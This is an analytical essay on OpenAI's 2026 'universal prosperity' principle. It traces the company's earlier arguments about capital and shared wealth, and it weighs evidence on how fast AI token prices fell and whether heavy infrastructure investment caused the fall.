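# OpenAI's universal prosperity principle and its case for making AI cheaper through massive investment

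## What the universal prosperity principle says

OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT, a chatbot with more than 900 million weekly users, according to the company's March 2026 funding announcement (OpenAI, 2026). Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In *Our principles* (2026), published on 26 April, chief executive Sam Altman set out five principles for pursuing this mission: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability.

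The third principle is an economic argument. Altman wants a future in which everyone can have an excellent life, and he thinks fully achieving it requires a huge amount of AI infrastructure at a much lower cost. He says this belief also explains why OpenAI does things that "look weird", such as buying a very large amount of computing power relative to its revenue of about $2 billion a month.

Journalists soon noticed that the principles could be used to defend business decisions. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* takes this angle, while Harvey (2026), in *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI's Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*, focuses on the date. The strongest version of this reading is that OpenAI bought the compute for other reasons and supplied the principle later.

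That leaves two questions. Did OpenAI hold this reason before it made the decisions that the reason is supposed to explain? Does heavy investment in infrastructure make AI cheaper and prosperity wider? These questions need separate answers, because whether a belief is sincere or convenient doesn't determine whether it is true.

### Compute, tokens and gigawatts

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run AI models. To train a model, developers feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections when it makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of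 dollars.

Inference happens afterwards, when someone uses the trained model. For example, a person asks for a travel plan, and the model produces an itinerary from what it has learned about geography, transport and food. A developer pays for a training run once, however many people use the model, but pays for inference on every request.

Many recent models are "reasoning" systems, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. These steps use more compute during inference but let the models solve harder problems. Two people with access to the same chatbot can therefore get quite different help, depending on how much compute goes into each answer.

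Companies usually measure and price this work in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may split into "un", "believe" and "able". OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens are about 75 English words. Sellers quote one price per million tokens for the text a user sends in and another, usually higher, for the text the model produces. In July 2026 OpenAI charged $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna, according to its *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). At that rate, 750,000 words of output cost about $1.20, compared with about $12 for the same words from the related model GPT-5.6 Terra.

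A model with a low price per token can still cost more than one with a higher price if it needs many more tokens for the same job. The total includes tokens that reasoning models produce but the user never sees, which OpenAI bills as output.

Data-centre developers describe their largest projects by electrical power, in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about what a typical nuclear reactor produces, according to Mueller's explainer for the US Department of Energy, *How Much Power Does A Nuclear Reactor Produce?* (2021). In January 2025 OpenAI committed to securing ten gigawatts of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published three days after Altman's post, reports that the company had already passed this target.

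### The passage, clause by clause

Altman begins with the goal: "We want a future where everyone can have an excellent life." He does not define an excellent life, and he says only that everyone "can" have one, which is a weaker goal than everyone having one.

OpenAI would pursue prosperity by giving everyone easy-to-use AI with "a lot of compute power" behind it. It expects that people would then find new ways to create value and greatly improve the quality of life for everyone, especially through new science. This combines two routes to prosperity. People can gain by using AI themselves, for example by doing a small business's accounts in half the time. They can also gain from a discovery that someone else made with AI, such as a new drug, even if they never use a chatbot. The case for giving everybody a lot of compute rests mainly on the first route, because the second could work with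 most of the compute in a few laboratories.

The claim is also about how much compute people get. OpenAI already offers a free version of ChatGPT, but a free service with tight limits could reach everyone and still provide far less compute than Altman describes.

He then sets two conditions for prosperity to be "fully realized and widely shared". First, governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone can take part in creating value. Second, "we need to build huge amounts of AI infrastructure" and invent technology that brings its cost "way down".

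Altman hedges twice in the first condition, about what governments *may* need to *consider*, but not in the second. He also doesn't name an economic model. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) mentioned portable benefits, tax modernization, public wealth funds and adaptive safety nets, which gives some idea of the range. Portable benefits help people who change jobs, while a public wealth fund could pay people who have no job. Altman's April wording covers taking part in creating value, but not receiving a share of it. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, from June, goes further and says everyone should have the opportunity for "a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates".

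The infrastructure condition is also ambiguous. It could mean that building on a huge scale and inventing new technology both lower the cost of AI, or that building only supplies capacity while new technology lowers the cost. OpenAI's other statements from 2026 support either reading. In the March funding announcement, OpenAI credited "algorithmic and hardware improvements" with reducing the cost of each token, but it also described access to compute as something that "structurally lowers the cost of delivery at scale". In November, OpenAI took the broader view in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, writing that more computing capacity "can help lower the cost of delivering AI". If new technology accounts for nearly all of the reduction, costs might fall about as fast with a much smaller buildout, and the wish for cheap AI explains less of what OpenAI has bought.

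Altman then lists three things OpenAI does that he says look weird: buying huge amounts of compute while revenue is relatively small, vertical integration, and pushing to build data centres all around the world. Vertical integration means that one company owns or designs several layers of its supply chain, such as chips, data centres, models and apps. He adds "and much more", which could cover almost any future expense. He writes that all of it is "driven by our fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity".

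Here Altman makes a claim about OpenAI's motives, while the rest of the passage is about what would be good and what it would take. A reader could accept all of the economics and still doubt this claim. A company with strong rivals has commercial reasons to buy compute. Less than four weeks earlier, when OpenAI announced its funding round, it called durable access to compute "the strategic advantage that compounds across the entire system". The two motives can coexist, but the sentence in the April post mentions only one of them.

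### The argument as a chain

With the missing steps filled in, the argument has six links:

1. More investment: OpenAI and its partners buy and build far more AI infrastructure than current revenue would support.
2. Cheaper infrastructure: this building, together with new technology, lowers the cost of each unit of compute.
3. Cheaper AI for users: the saving reaches people as lower prices, or as more AI for the same money.
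4. Wider use: more people use AI, and they use it for more things.
5. More value created: people turn that use into income, better services and scientific discoveries.
6. Value widely shared: the gains reach people generally, with help from new economic models if necessary.

Altman says that more investment and cheaper infrastructure are needed. He presents the creation of value as a belief, and says that sharing it widely depends partly on governments. In the post, he describes wide use as the means to prosperity, but he does not say that low prices will lead to wide use. He discusses the cost of infrastructure, which OpenAI and its partners bear, but never the price that anyone pays for AI.

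Lower costs often lead to lower prices, but they do not have to. A company whose costs fall can cut its prices, keep the savings, or spend them on training a larger model, and a company that spends much more than it earns has good reason to keep them. Its choice depends largely on whether customers can go elsewhere. The Decoder observed that Altman focuses on users' access and does not present a landscape of competing providers as an alternative to concentrated power. That observation was about power, but it also applies to prices, because savings usually reach buyers through competition between sellers.

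Four months later, OpenAI's chief financial officer made the missing step explicit. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) wrote that more productive compute and a more competitive supply base help OpenAI to serve customers at lower cost and to "carry those efficiency gains through to users". But the competition she means is among OpenAI's suppliers, which lowers OpenAI's costs without putting pressure on it to pass the savings on.

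Friar appeals to the Jevons paradox to argue that lower prices will lead to wider use. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption, because efficiency made steam power worth using in more places. Friar expects the same of AI. A company that could never afford to have every contract reviewed, for example, might do so once the review costs very little. The mechanism is plausible, and it links lower prices to continued investment, because total spending on compute can keep rising while each unit gets cheaper. It gives less reason to expect that use will spread to "everyone", because consumption also rises when heavy users use more. OpenAI itself describes a "capability overhang", the gap in productivity between power users of AI and everybody else.

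OpenAI also explains this spending with what it calls a flywheel, in which more compute produces better models, better models attract more use, and more use brings in revenue that the company reinvests in compute. Both arguments begin with investment, but the flywheel depends chiefly on better models and produces revenue for OpenAI, while the prosperity argument depends on lower costs that benefit the public. A company could sustain the flywheel for years by selling increasingly capable models at high prices to customers who can pay, which would be a sound business but would leave most of the prosperity argument untested.

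Altman gives no figure for how far costs should fall, no deadline, and no result that would count against the argument. These omissions matter because he uses the principle to justify particular purchases, which have prices and delivery dates. A one-page statement of principles that only set a goal would not need a forecast. Friar came closer to a test in July, when she argued in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* that the right measure is the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, errors and human oversight. She promised to judge progress by how much useful work AI makes possible, how efficiently OpenAI delivers it and how widely people can share the benefits, but set no threshold for any of these.

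Later versions of the principle are shorter. In the June policy agenda, OpenAI kept all five headings but cut universal prosperity down to its opening sentence about an excellent life. On OpenAI's web page *Our approach to public policy*, the heading is "Prosperity", again with only the goal beneath it. Both lists omit the infrastructure condition, the part that people might dispute, although OpenAI continued to argue for infrastructure elsewhere.

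### Prosperity beside the other principles

In the fifth principle, adaptability, Altman writes that OpenAI will update its positions as it learns and will be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. He is "quite confident" that universal prosperity will remain important, but he can imagine, for example, periods in which OpenAI has to trade "some empowerment for more resilience". He uses "empowerment" to mean giving users broad freedom to pursue their own goals with AI, and "resilience" to mean society's defences against AI's risks, such as models that make it easier to create a new pathogen.

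So OpenAI keeps prosperity as a goal but treats users' freedom as negotiable, even though the prosperity passage depends on that freedom. In that passage, people create value by having powerful AI and finding new uses for it. If OpenAI withholds its most capable models from the public, or narrows what people may do with them, the goal remains but people have fewer ways to reach it. This problem had become more pressing by 30 November 2026, when Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Such a limit is compatible with cheap AI for everyone, but it would restrict how powerful that AI could be. Altman's case for prosperity in April included no such limit.

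## 2015 to 2024: early arguments about capital and shared wealth

When OpenAI first promised to spread the benefits of AI widely, it did not expect this to cost much. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It planned to do this mostly by encouraging staff to publish their papers and code, and by sharing any patents with the world. Altman, Elon Musk, Amazon Web Services and other backers committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years.

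Papers cost almost nothing to copy, so this plan needed neither cheap compute nor huge data centres. In a December 2024 history of its structure, OpenAI (2024) recalled thinking early on that progress came from top researchers' ideas and that "supercomputing clusters were less important".

### From donations to capped profits

In a March 2024 post, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its founders changed their minds in early 2017, when they tried to work out how much compute AGI might take and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. Donors gave the nonprofit about $137 million in cash, plus cloud credits and discounts. OpenAI published the post in response to a lawsuit from Musk, so it had an interest in showing that the need for money was real and that Musk had known about it. But the post also quoted an email that Musk sent in December 2018: "This needs billions per year immediately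 or forget it." The email is better evidence than OpenAI's later recollection, because OpenAI had no product and no giant purchases to defend when Musk sent it.

OpenAI first included its need for money in its principles in the 2018 Charter. Under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", it committed to using any influence over AGI's deployment "to ensure it is used for the benefit of all". It also said it anticipated "needing to marshal substantial resources" to fulfil its mission, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest that "could compromise broad benefit".

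The Charter already addressed both capital and shared benefit. OpenAI needed money to build AGI, but it worried that people with a financial stake might then get in the way of sharing the benefits. In 2026, Altman instead argued that heavy spending was the way to share them.

A year later, on 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) responded to this worry by announcing OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit. It said it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much while still serving its mission.

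Each investor agreed in advance to a maximum return, which OpenAI set at 100 times the investment for the first round and expected to be lower in later rounds. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would own anything beyond that. The first round raised more than $100 million, so its investors could together collect more than $10 billion before reaching the cap. The cap might never have mattered if OpenAI had become merely a very successful company, but OpenAI expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, in which case most of the money would go to the nonprofit.

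The 2019 announcement contains no argument for making AI cheap for users, since OpenAI was then "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products" and wanted compute for research. That October, Vanian (2019) reported in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* that Altman had made the title's prediction at a technology conference. Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the same audience that AGI was "actually a really expensive endeavor". Microsoft had already agreed to invest $1 billion, and OpenAI would run its projects exclusively on Microsoft's cloud.

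In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI said the cap was meant to reduce the temptation to "capture value without bound" and deploy something catastrophically dangerous, and to share the benefits with society. OpenAI replaced the capped structure with ordinary shares in its October 2025 recapitalization, which its chair, Taylor (2025), presented as a simplification in *Built to benefit everyone*.

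### A dividend for every adult

The cap covered only OpenAI's profits. In "Moore's Law for Everything", an essay published on 16 March 2021, Altman (2021) proposed a way to share the wealth of the whole American economy.

In the essay, Altman expected AI to do more and more of the work that people do, which would push the price of many kinds of labour "toward zero". Goods would become cheaper because wages make up much of the cost at many stages of production. If robots built a house from local materials with solar power, the house would cost little more than renting the robots, which would be cheap if other robots had made them.

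Moore's law is the observation that chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asked readers to imagine everything, including housing and education, halving in price at that pace for decades, though he did not forecast this. A $320,000 house would then cost $10,000 after ten years. His own example of a house built "on land you already own" leaves out the price of land. Land is in fixed supply, and elsewhere in the essay he expected its total value to double in a decade. Even if robots made building much cheaper in an expensive city, most people might still be unable to afford a home there.

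Falling wages are good for buyers and bad for anyone who lives on a wage. Altman wrote that without a change in policy "most people will end up worse off than they are today". His remedy was an American Equity Fund, which would collect two taxes every year:

- 2.5% of the market value of companies above a certain size, which they would pay in their own shares.
- 2.5% of the value of all privately held land, which owners would pay in dollars.

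The fund would distribute the shares and dollars to every citizen over 18. Altman projected that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year after a decade. He valued US companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double in ten years, to a total of $160 trillion. He then subtracted 15% because taxing an asset makes it less valuable, which left $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults.

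About $8,500 of this would arrive as company shares and only $5,100 as cash, so many people would have to sell shares to pay their rent. Without the doubling, each adult would get half as much, $6,800 at 2021 values with the same 15% deduction. Altman based the growth in company values on the average of the past century, so the projection does not depend on an AI boom. He thought the dividend could be much higher if AI sped up growth.

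The figure looks somewhat optimistic for two reasons. He counted the value of all US companies, although the tax would exempt those below the threshold. He also wanted to phase the tax in, with the full 2.5% applying only once the economy had grown by 50%. He wrote that the last 50% increase had taken 13 years, so at that pace the full payment would come about three years later than he projected.

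Altman wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the tax to a set range, so that voters could not keep raising their own payments. He also wanted a ban on borrowing against future payments. He admitted that companies might hand more money to shareholders instead of reinvesting it.

Altman's 2021 essay is far more definite about sharing wealth than the universal prosperity principle. OpenAI returned to a similar idea in 2026, when it proposed a public wealth fund that would pay returns directly to citizens, according to Fortune (2026). But the essay called the technological revolution "unstoppable" and took powerful AI as given, without suggesting that anyone first had to build vast amounts of compute or lower its cost. Altman expected AI to make other things cheap and did not discuss the price of AI itself.

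### What $1,000 a month changed

Altman also helped pay for a large test of cash payments based on the idea of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman backed, organised the research, and OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments through it, according to the University of Toronto Department of Economics.

In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) studied 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. For three years, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month, and the other 2,000, the control group, received $50 a month. Participants' households had earned about $29,900 on average in 2019, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40%. At $12,000 a year, it was close to the dividend Altman had projected.

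In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the larger payment reduced recipients' participation in the labour market by 4.1 percentage points and their working time by one to two hours a week. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* give a smaller gap in employment at the end of the programme, with 72% of recipients and 74% of the control group in work. The revised paper uses administrative records as well as surveys, and the records appear to show a larger effect.

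Recipients mostly used the extra time for leisure. They did not find better jobs. They expressed more interest in starting a business, but the researchers found no significant increase in the number who did. They spent most of the money on everyday goods and services, with smaller increases for durable goods and education.

The effects on health were disappointing. Stress, mental distress and food insecurity fell significantly in the first year, but the improvements had faded by the second and third, according to the study report quoted by Futurism. Recipients also reported more disabilities that limited their work, which Vivalt and colleagues think may reflect more visits to doctors. OpenResearch concluded that cash alone cannot solve problems such as chronic illness, lack of childcare or expensive housing.

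These results are evidence against the hope that a payment of this size would by itself give people an excellent life. They are much weaker evidence about Altman's scenario, in which AI pushes wages down while everybody gets a dividend. The 1,000 recipients were spread too thinly across 19 counties to affect local rents or wages, and pay for low-income workers was rising quickly at the time. The reduction in work would also matter less if AI could do that work.

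### A slice of compute in place of cash

Altman had doubts about cash before the results came out. In May 2024, on the *All-In* podcast, he wondered whether the future might look "more like Universal Basic Compute than Universal Basic Income". In remarks quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, he described everybody getting a share of the computing capacity behind GPT-7, an imagined future model, and being able to use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. He said that a person would then "own part of" the productivity. TechSpot noted that he didn't elaborate.

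The plan's appeal is that people would own a share of what produces wealth, so they could not lose out simply because labour had become cheap. But the aim of making compute cheaper works against anyone who would sell their share for income. If a slice resells for $1,000 a month and the market price of compute halves, a slice of the same size brings in only $500. That hurts people who need the money for groceries, but not those who use the compute for their own projects. A fixed percentage of all capacity would hold its value better, provided that capacity grew as fast as the price fell. One Slashdot commenter objected to the idea by comparing a chatbot company's enthusiasm for it to the farm lobby's interest in welfare programmes that buy its products.

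In the same interview, Altman gave an early version of the claim that ordinary users would create the value. He wanted AI tools to be free or "not-that-expensive" so that people could use them to "invent the future", rather than have a "magic AGI in the sky" invent it for them. He was sad that OpenAI could not yet give free users a model as good as GPT-4, its best at the time, and agreed that cost was the obstacle. He expected costs to fall, eventually making "intelligence too cheap to meter". The cost of computing was now one reason some people got worse AI than others, which it could not have been in 2019.

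### The Intelligence Age and the blueprint

Altman connected these ideas to infrastructure in "The Intelligence Age", an essay he published on his personal website on 23 September 2024. In a passage that the technology writer Siegler quotes, Altman wrote that "to put AI into the hands of as many people as possible", it was necessary to "drive down the cost of compute and make it abundant", which would take a lot of energy and chips. He warned that without enough infrastructure, AI would become a scarce resource that people fought wars over and "mostly a tool for rich people".

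This argument, made in September 2024, is the core of the infrastructure condition in the universal prosperity principle, which OpenAI published 19 months later. It also came four months before OpenAI's January 2025 commitment to ten gigawatts, so Altman did not invent it in April 2026 to excuse the previous year's compute purchases.

Altman already wanted to build on an enormous scale before he published the essay. In February 2024, *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) reported that he hoped to raise up to $7 trillion for a chip project, about 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. In May, Hetzner (2024) described him as believing that any cost was justified in pursuit of AGI. In the week of the essay, OpenAI was reportedly closing a funding round of around $6 billion, which Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) said gave him "plenty of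 incentive" to describe how valuable AI could become. The Star's *Why is OpenAI trying to raise so much money?* (2024) described a plan to add chips and data centres that would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI argued that the whole industry would benefit, including its rivals.

In 2019 OpenAI thought it would need to raise around $10 billion to build AGI. By December 2024 it expected to spend $37.5 billion in 2029 alone, according to The Star's *Why does OpenAI need so much money?* (2024).

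Seven weeks after the essay, OpenAI made its case to American policymakers on quite different grounds. In its *Infrastructure Blueprint for the US*, dated 13 November 2024, OpenAI (2024) said that "infrastructure is destiny" and promised tens of thousands of jobs, higher productivity and growth, and a modernised electricity grid. It also warned that an estimated $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested and would go to Chinese-backed projects if it did not go to American-backed ones.

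The company made five proposals:

1. AI economic zones, where states would get incentives to speed up permits.
2. A National Transmission Highway Act to expand power lines, fibre and gas pipelines.
3. Government backstops for expensive energy projects, such as commitments to buy their power, which would reduce the risk to private investors.
4. A North American compact to pool capital, supply chains and talent, which could later extend to allies elsewhere.
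5. Use of the US Navy's experience with small nuclear reactors to help build civilian ones.

The blueprint repeats a line from "The Intelligence Age" about a path "paved with compute, energy, and human will", but omits Altman's warning that AI could become a tool for the rich and doesn't mention lowering the cost of compute. OpenAI did write about widely distributed access and benefits. It also suggested that states subsidising AI projects could reserve some of the new compute for public universities, a small, practical way to share capacity. It is normal to talk to a government about jobs and national security, but OpenAI had several reasons for the same buildout and chose among them according to the audience, so the prosperity argument may not have been what drove its decisions.

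By then, most of the six-link argument had been published in pieces across these documents. OpenAI had been asking for much more investment since 2019, and in 2024 Altman had called for cheaper compute, wide use and value created by users. The promise to share the benefits dated from 2015, and Altman's most detailed plan for keeping it dated from 2021.

The argument was weakest in linking cheaper infrastructure to cheaper AI for users. Altman hoped to give good models away, but neither he nor OpenAI had explained why savings would reach users, or how building more would make each unit of compute cheaper. OpenAI had also not yet claimed, as Altman would in 2026, that a belief in universal prosperity drove its purchases. In December 2024, it explained why it needed more capital than it had imagined by pointing to the hundreds of billions of dollars that other major companies were investing.

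## 2023 to 2025: how the price of AI fell and what caused it

In February 2025, a month after OpenAI committed to ten gigawatts, Altman published *Three Observations*, an essay on the economics of AI. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that "lower prices lead to much more use". As an example, he said the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, listed both the claim and the example among three "scaling principles" in a submission to the White House on 13 March about the government's planned AI strategy.

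The essay comes close to the universal prosperity principle. Altman was still open to giving everybody a "compute budget", but he saw many ways in which "just relentlessly driving the cost of intelligence as low as possible" could have the same effect. He argued that investment would make AI more capable, but not that it would lower the cost. He wrote that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources put into it. Each further gain is worth so much, in his view, that he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop. He reported the falling cost as a separate trend and didn't explain it. By July he was taking some credit for it, and Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying "we've been able to drive down the cost of each unit of intelligence".

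### The GPT-4 example

The 150-fold figure doesn't match GPT-4o's list prices. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, averaged list prices on the assumption that users send in three tokens for every one they get back. Its average for GPT-4 was $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. GPT-4o cost $7.50 when OpenAI launched it in May 2024, a fivefold fall, and $4.38 after a price cut in August, nearly a ninefold fall from GPT-4. In *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng used a slightly different average and found a similar fall, from $36 to $4 in 17 months, or about 79% a year.

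GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI launched in July 2024, does fit. It cost $0.26, about 1/144 of GPT-4's price.

Whether GPT-4o mini offered the same "level of AI" as GPT-4 depends on the task. In Epoch's data, it beat GPT-4 in a ranking where people compare chatbots' answers, but it doesn't appear among the models that matched GPT-4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The choice of model also changes the annual rate. The price fell by a factor of four or five a year if we use GPT-4o and about 42 if we use GPT-4o mini, neither of which is very close to ten.

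### How fast prices fell

In its main study, Epoch chose a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) and a score on it, such as GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. It then went through models in order of release, kept each one that reached the score at a lower price than any earlier model, and fitted an exponential trend to those prices. The price of matching GPT-4 on the science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks and a range of scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

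These rates are much faster than Altman's, but there are reasons to discount them. Some of the trends may rest on as few as four prices. The fastest all began after January 2024, and Epoch was unsure whether they would last. It also left out reasoning models, which use many more tokens for the same question. Developers sometimes tune their models to well-known tests, so a cheap model can match GPT-4's score without being as useful.

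Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, reports that the price of matching an older model, GPT-3.5, on MMLU fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Stanford HAI gives the period as "approximately 18 months", but the release dates in Epoch's data are 22 months apart, which reduces the annual rate of decline from about 43-fold to about 22-fold. The same two prices appear in Epoch's dataset, so the figure is not independent evidence.

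*The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (2025), found slower declines. It measured the cost of running a whole test by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used, including the extra tokens used by reasoning models. The study used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and focused on the models with the best scores for the money. The cost of achieving a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on graduate-level science questions (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for software engineering was 4.7-fold a year, but the interval was so wide that costs might not have fallen at all.

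The average combines very different rates of decline. Costs fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest science scores, but only 1.7-fold a year among those with the lowest.

All of these estimates apply to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, which most buyers don't do. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index from 21,024 list prices, including those of models that were poor value. From January 2025 to July 2026, the typical price at a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year (interval roughly 10% to 59%), with the whole fall coming in 2025. The price of any particular model fell by only about 7% a year. Prices at constant capability fell because new models did more for similar money, so a company that kept its product on the same model would have gained almost nothing.

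Zhu also describes an index from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or about 2.4-fold a year.

Tenfold a year is a reasonable rough estimate of how fast the lowest price of reaching a fixed test score fell, especially for a score that only the best models had recently reached. It greatly overstates the fall for the typical buyer. Guido Appenzeller reported the tenfold annual fall before OpenAI did, in a November 2024 post for the venture capital firm a16z, and warned that the rate "may slow down". Two or three years of prices from a very young industry are too little evidence for a scaling principle that investors or governments could rely on for the next decade.

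### What a token costs to produce

The largest direct cost of answering a request is the time it takes on a chip. The basic formula is:

cost per million tokens = hourly chip cost ÷ tokens per hour × 1,000,000

The hourly cost of a chip includes its purchase price, spread over its working life, plus interest, electricity, the building and staff.

Suppose, for illustration, that a chip costs $3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour. A million tokens then cost $0.83. If the chip is idle half the time, the same $3 pays for only 1.8 million tokens, and the cost per million rises to $1.67. If the chip is always busy and better software quadruples its output, the cost falls to $0.21. Full use and better software together therefore cut the cost from $1.67 to $0.21, a factor of eight, on the same chip.

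Improvements in different parts of the formula multiply, as *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found for hardware and algorithms in training. If chips become 30% cheaper and software doubles their output, the cost of a token falls by 65%. This is one reason AI could get cheaper much faster than the chips it runs on.

### How much came from software, chips and competition

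Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes by studying open-weight models, which developers publish for any company to run. Several companies usually sell access to the same model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. The researchers therefore treated falling prices for these models as falling costs. They divided out the fall in hardware costs, about 30% a year, and attributed the rest to better algorithms. If prices fell faster with closed models included, the difference was a sign of shrinking profit margins.

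Dividing their published rates gives this rough breakdown:

| Annual fall in cost at a given score | Science questions | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|
| All best-value models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Due to cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Due to algorithms (open-weight fall ÷ hardware) | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Due to thinner margins (all models ÷ open-weight) | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |

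Better algorithms contributed the most on both tests, at about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relies on this estimate and notes that algorithms have reduced the compute needed for training at a similar rate, which gives the estimate some support.

The estimated algorithmic gain on the science questions is still uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. The gain disappears if the sample includes every open-weight model rather than only those that were good value when released.

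A more basic problem for the prosperity argument is that "algorithms" here means everything the hardware trend doesn't explain. If the companies that host open models kept their chips busier, borrowed more cheaply or learned from experience, the threefold figure includes those savings too. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) has the same problem. It attributes essentially all of the fall in token costs to software and model design, and about none of it to chips, but it credits software with whatever chip prices don't explain. These studies make it unlikely that cheaper chips caused most of the fall in price, but they don't rule out a contribution from the scale of the buildout.

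### What one company's spending can change

A falling price supports Altman's argument only if it falls because companies like OpenAI build so much. The causes of the fall differ a lot in how much they depend on how much those companies build.

Of the causes of the price fall, better algorithms are the hardest to credit to data centres. A model consists of numbers called parameters, and the chip does arithmetic with them for every token, so a smaller model is cheaper to run. In 2022 the smallest model to score above 60% on the MMLU benchmark had 540 billion parameters. By 2024 a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion could do it, according to Stanford HAI (2025). Developers achieved this partly by training small models on much more text than they had previously thought worthwhile. Another method, mixture of experts, splits a model into parts and uses only a few of them for each token. The Chinese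 company DeepSeek built a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion for each token, which cuts the computation about 18-fold.

A company can make some of this progress by buying compute, because engineers have to train many models to find out which designs work. But progress doesn't seem to require the most compute. Du puts the cost of training DeepSeek's model at $5.4 million, compared with $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. DeepSeek bought little compute by OpenAI's standards, but it still pushed prices down across the market. Adding capacity to answer users' requests would not have produced DeepSeek's new design.

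Chips improve because designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers such as TSMC spend heavily on research and recover the cost from all their customers. They might expand sooner if they received a very large order. But the improved chips are usually available to everyone, so the buyer can't claim credit for much of the improvement. A buyer can contribute more by designing chips for its own models, as OpenAI later set out to do.

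Using chips more fully depends on having enough customers. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it can use the same fetch for many people's requests at once. Providers therefore save money by handling requests in large batches. Du lists batch size and the share of time that chips are busy among the main influences on running costs. A big provider can keep its chips busier by serving customers in different time zones and using quiet hours for research. Buying more chips helps if the provider has been turning customers away, but it raises the cost per token if demand stays the same. In the invented example, a company that doubled its chips without finding new customers would raise its cost from $0.83 to $1.67.

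Learning by doing fits Altman's case best, because building itself lowers the cost. Engineers who have built ten data centres should be able to build the eleventh faster and with fewer mistakes. In many industries, unit costs have fallen by a fairly steady percentage each time total output doubled. Scale also brings bulk discounts and spreads fixed costs, such as software engineers' salaries, over more tokens.

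Global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or 1.7 doublings a year, according to the United Nations University (UNU). If each doubling cut costs by 20%, a rate assumed here for illustration, learning would lower costs by about 32% a year. That is similar to the measured fall in hardware costs, and may already be part of it, but it is far less than a tenfold, or 90%, fall. For learning alone to cut costs tenfold a year at this rate, output would have to double more than ten times a year, growing over a thousandfold. The 3.3-fold growth also came from the whole industry, of which OpenAI is only one part.

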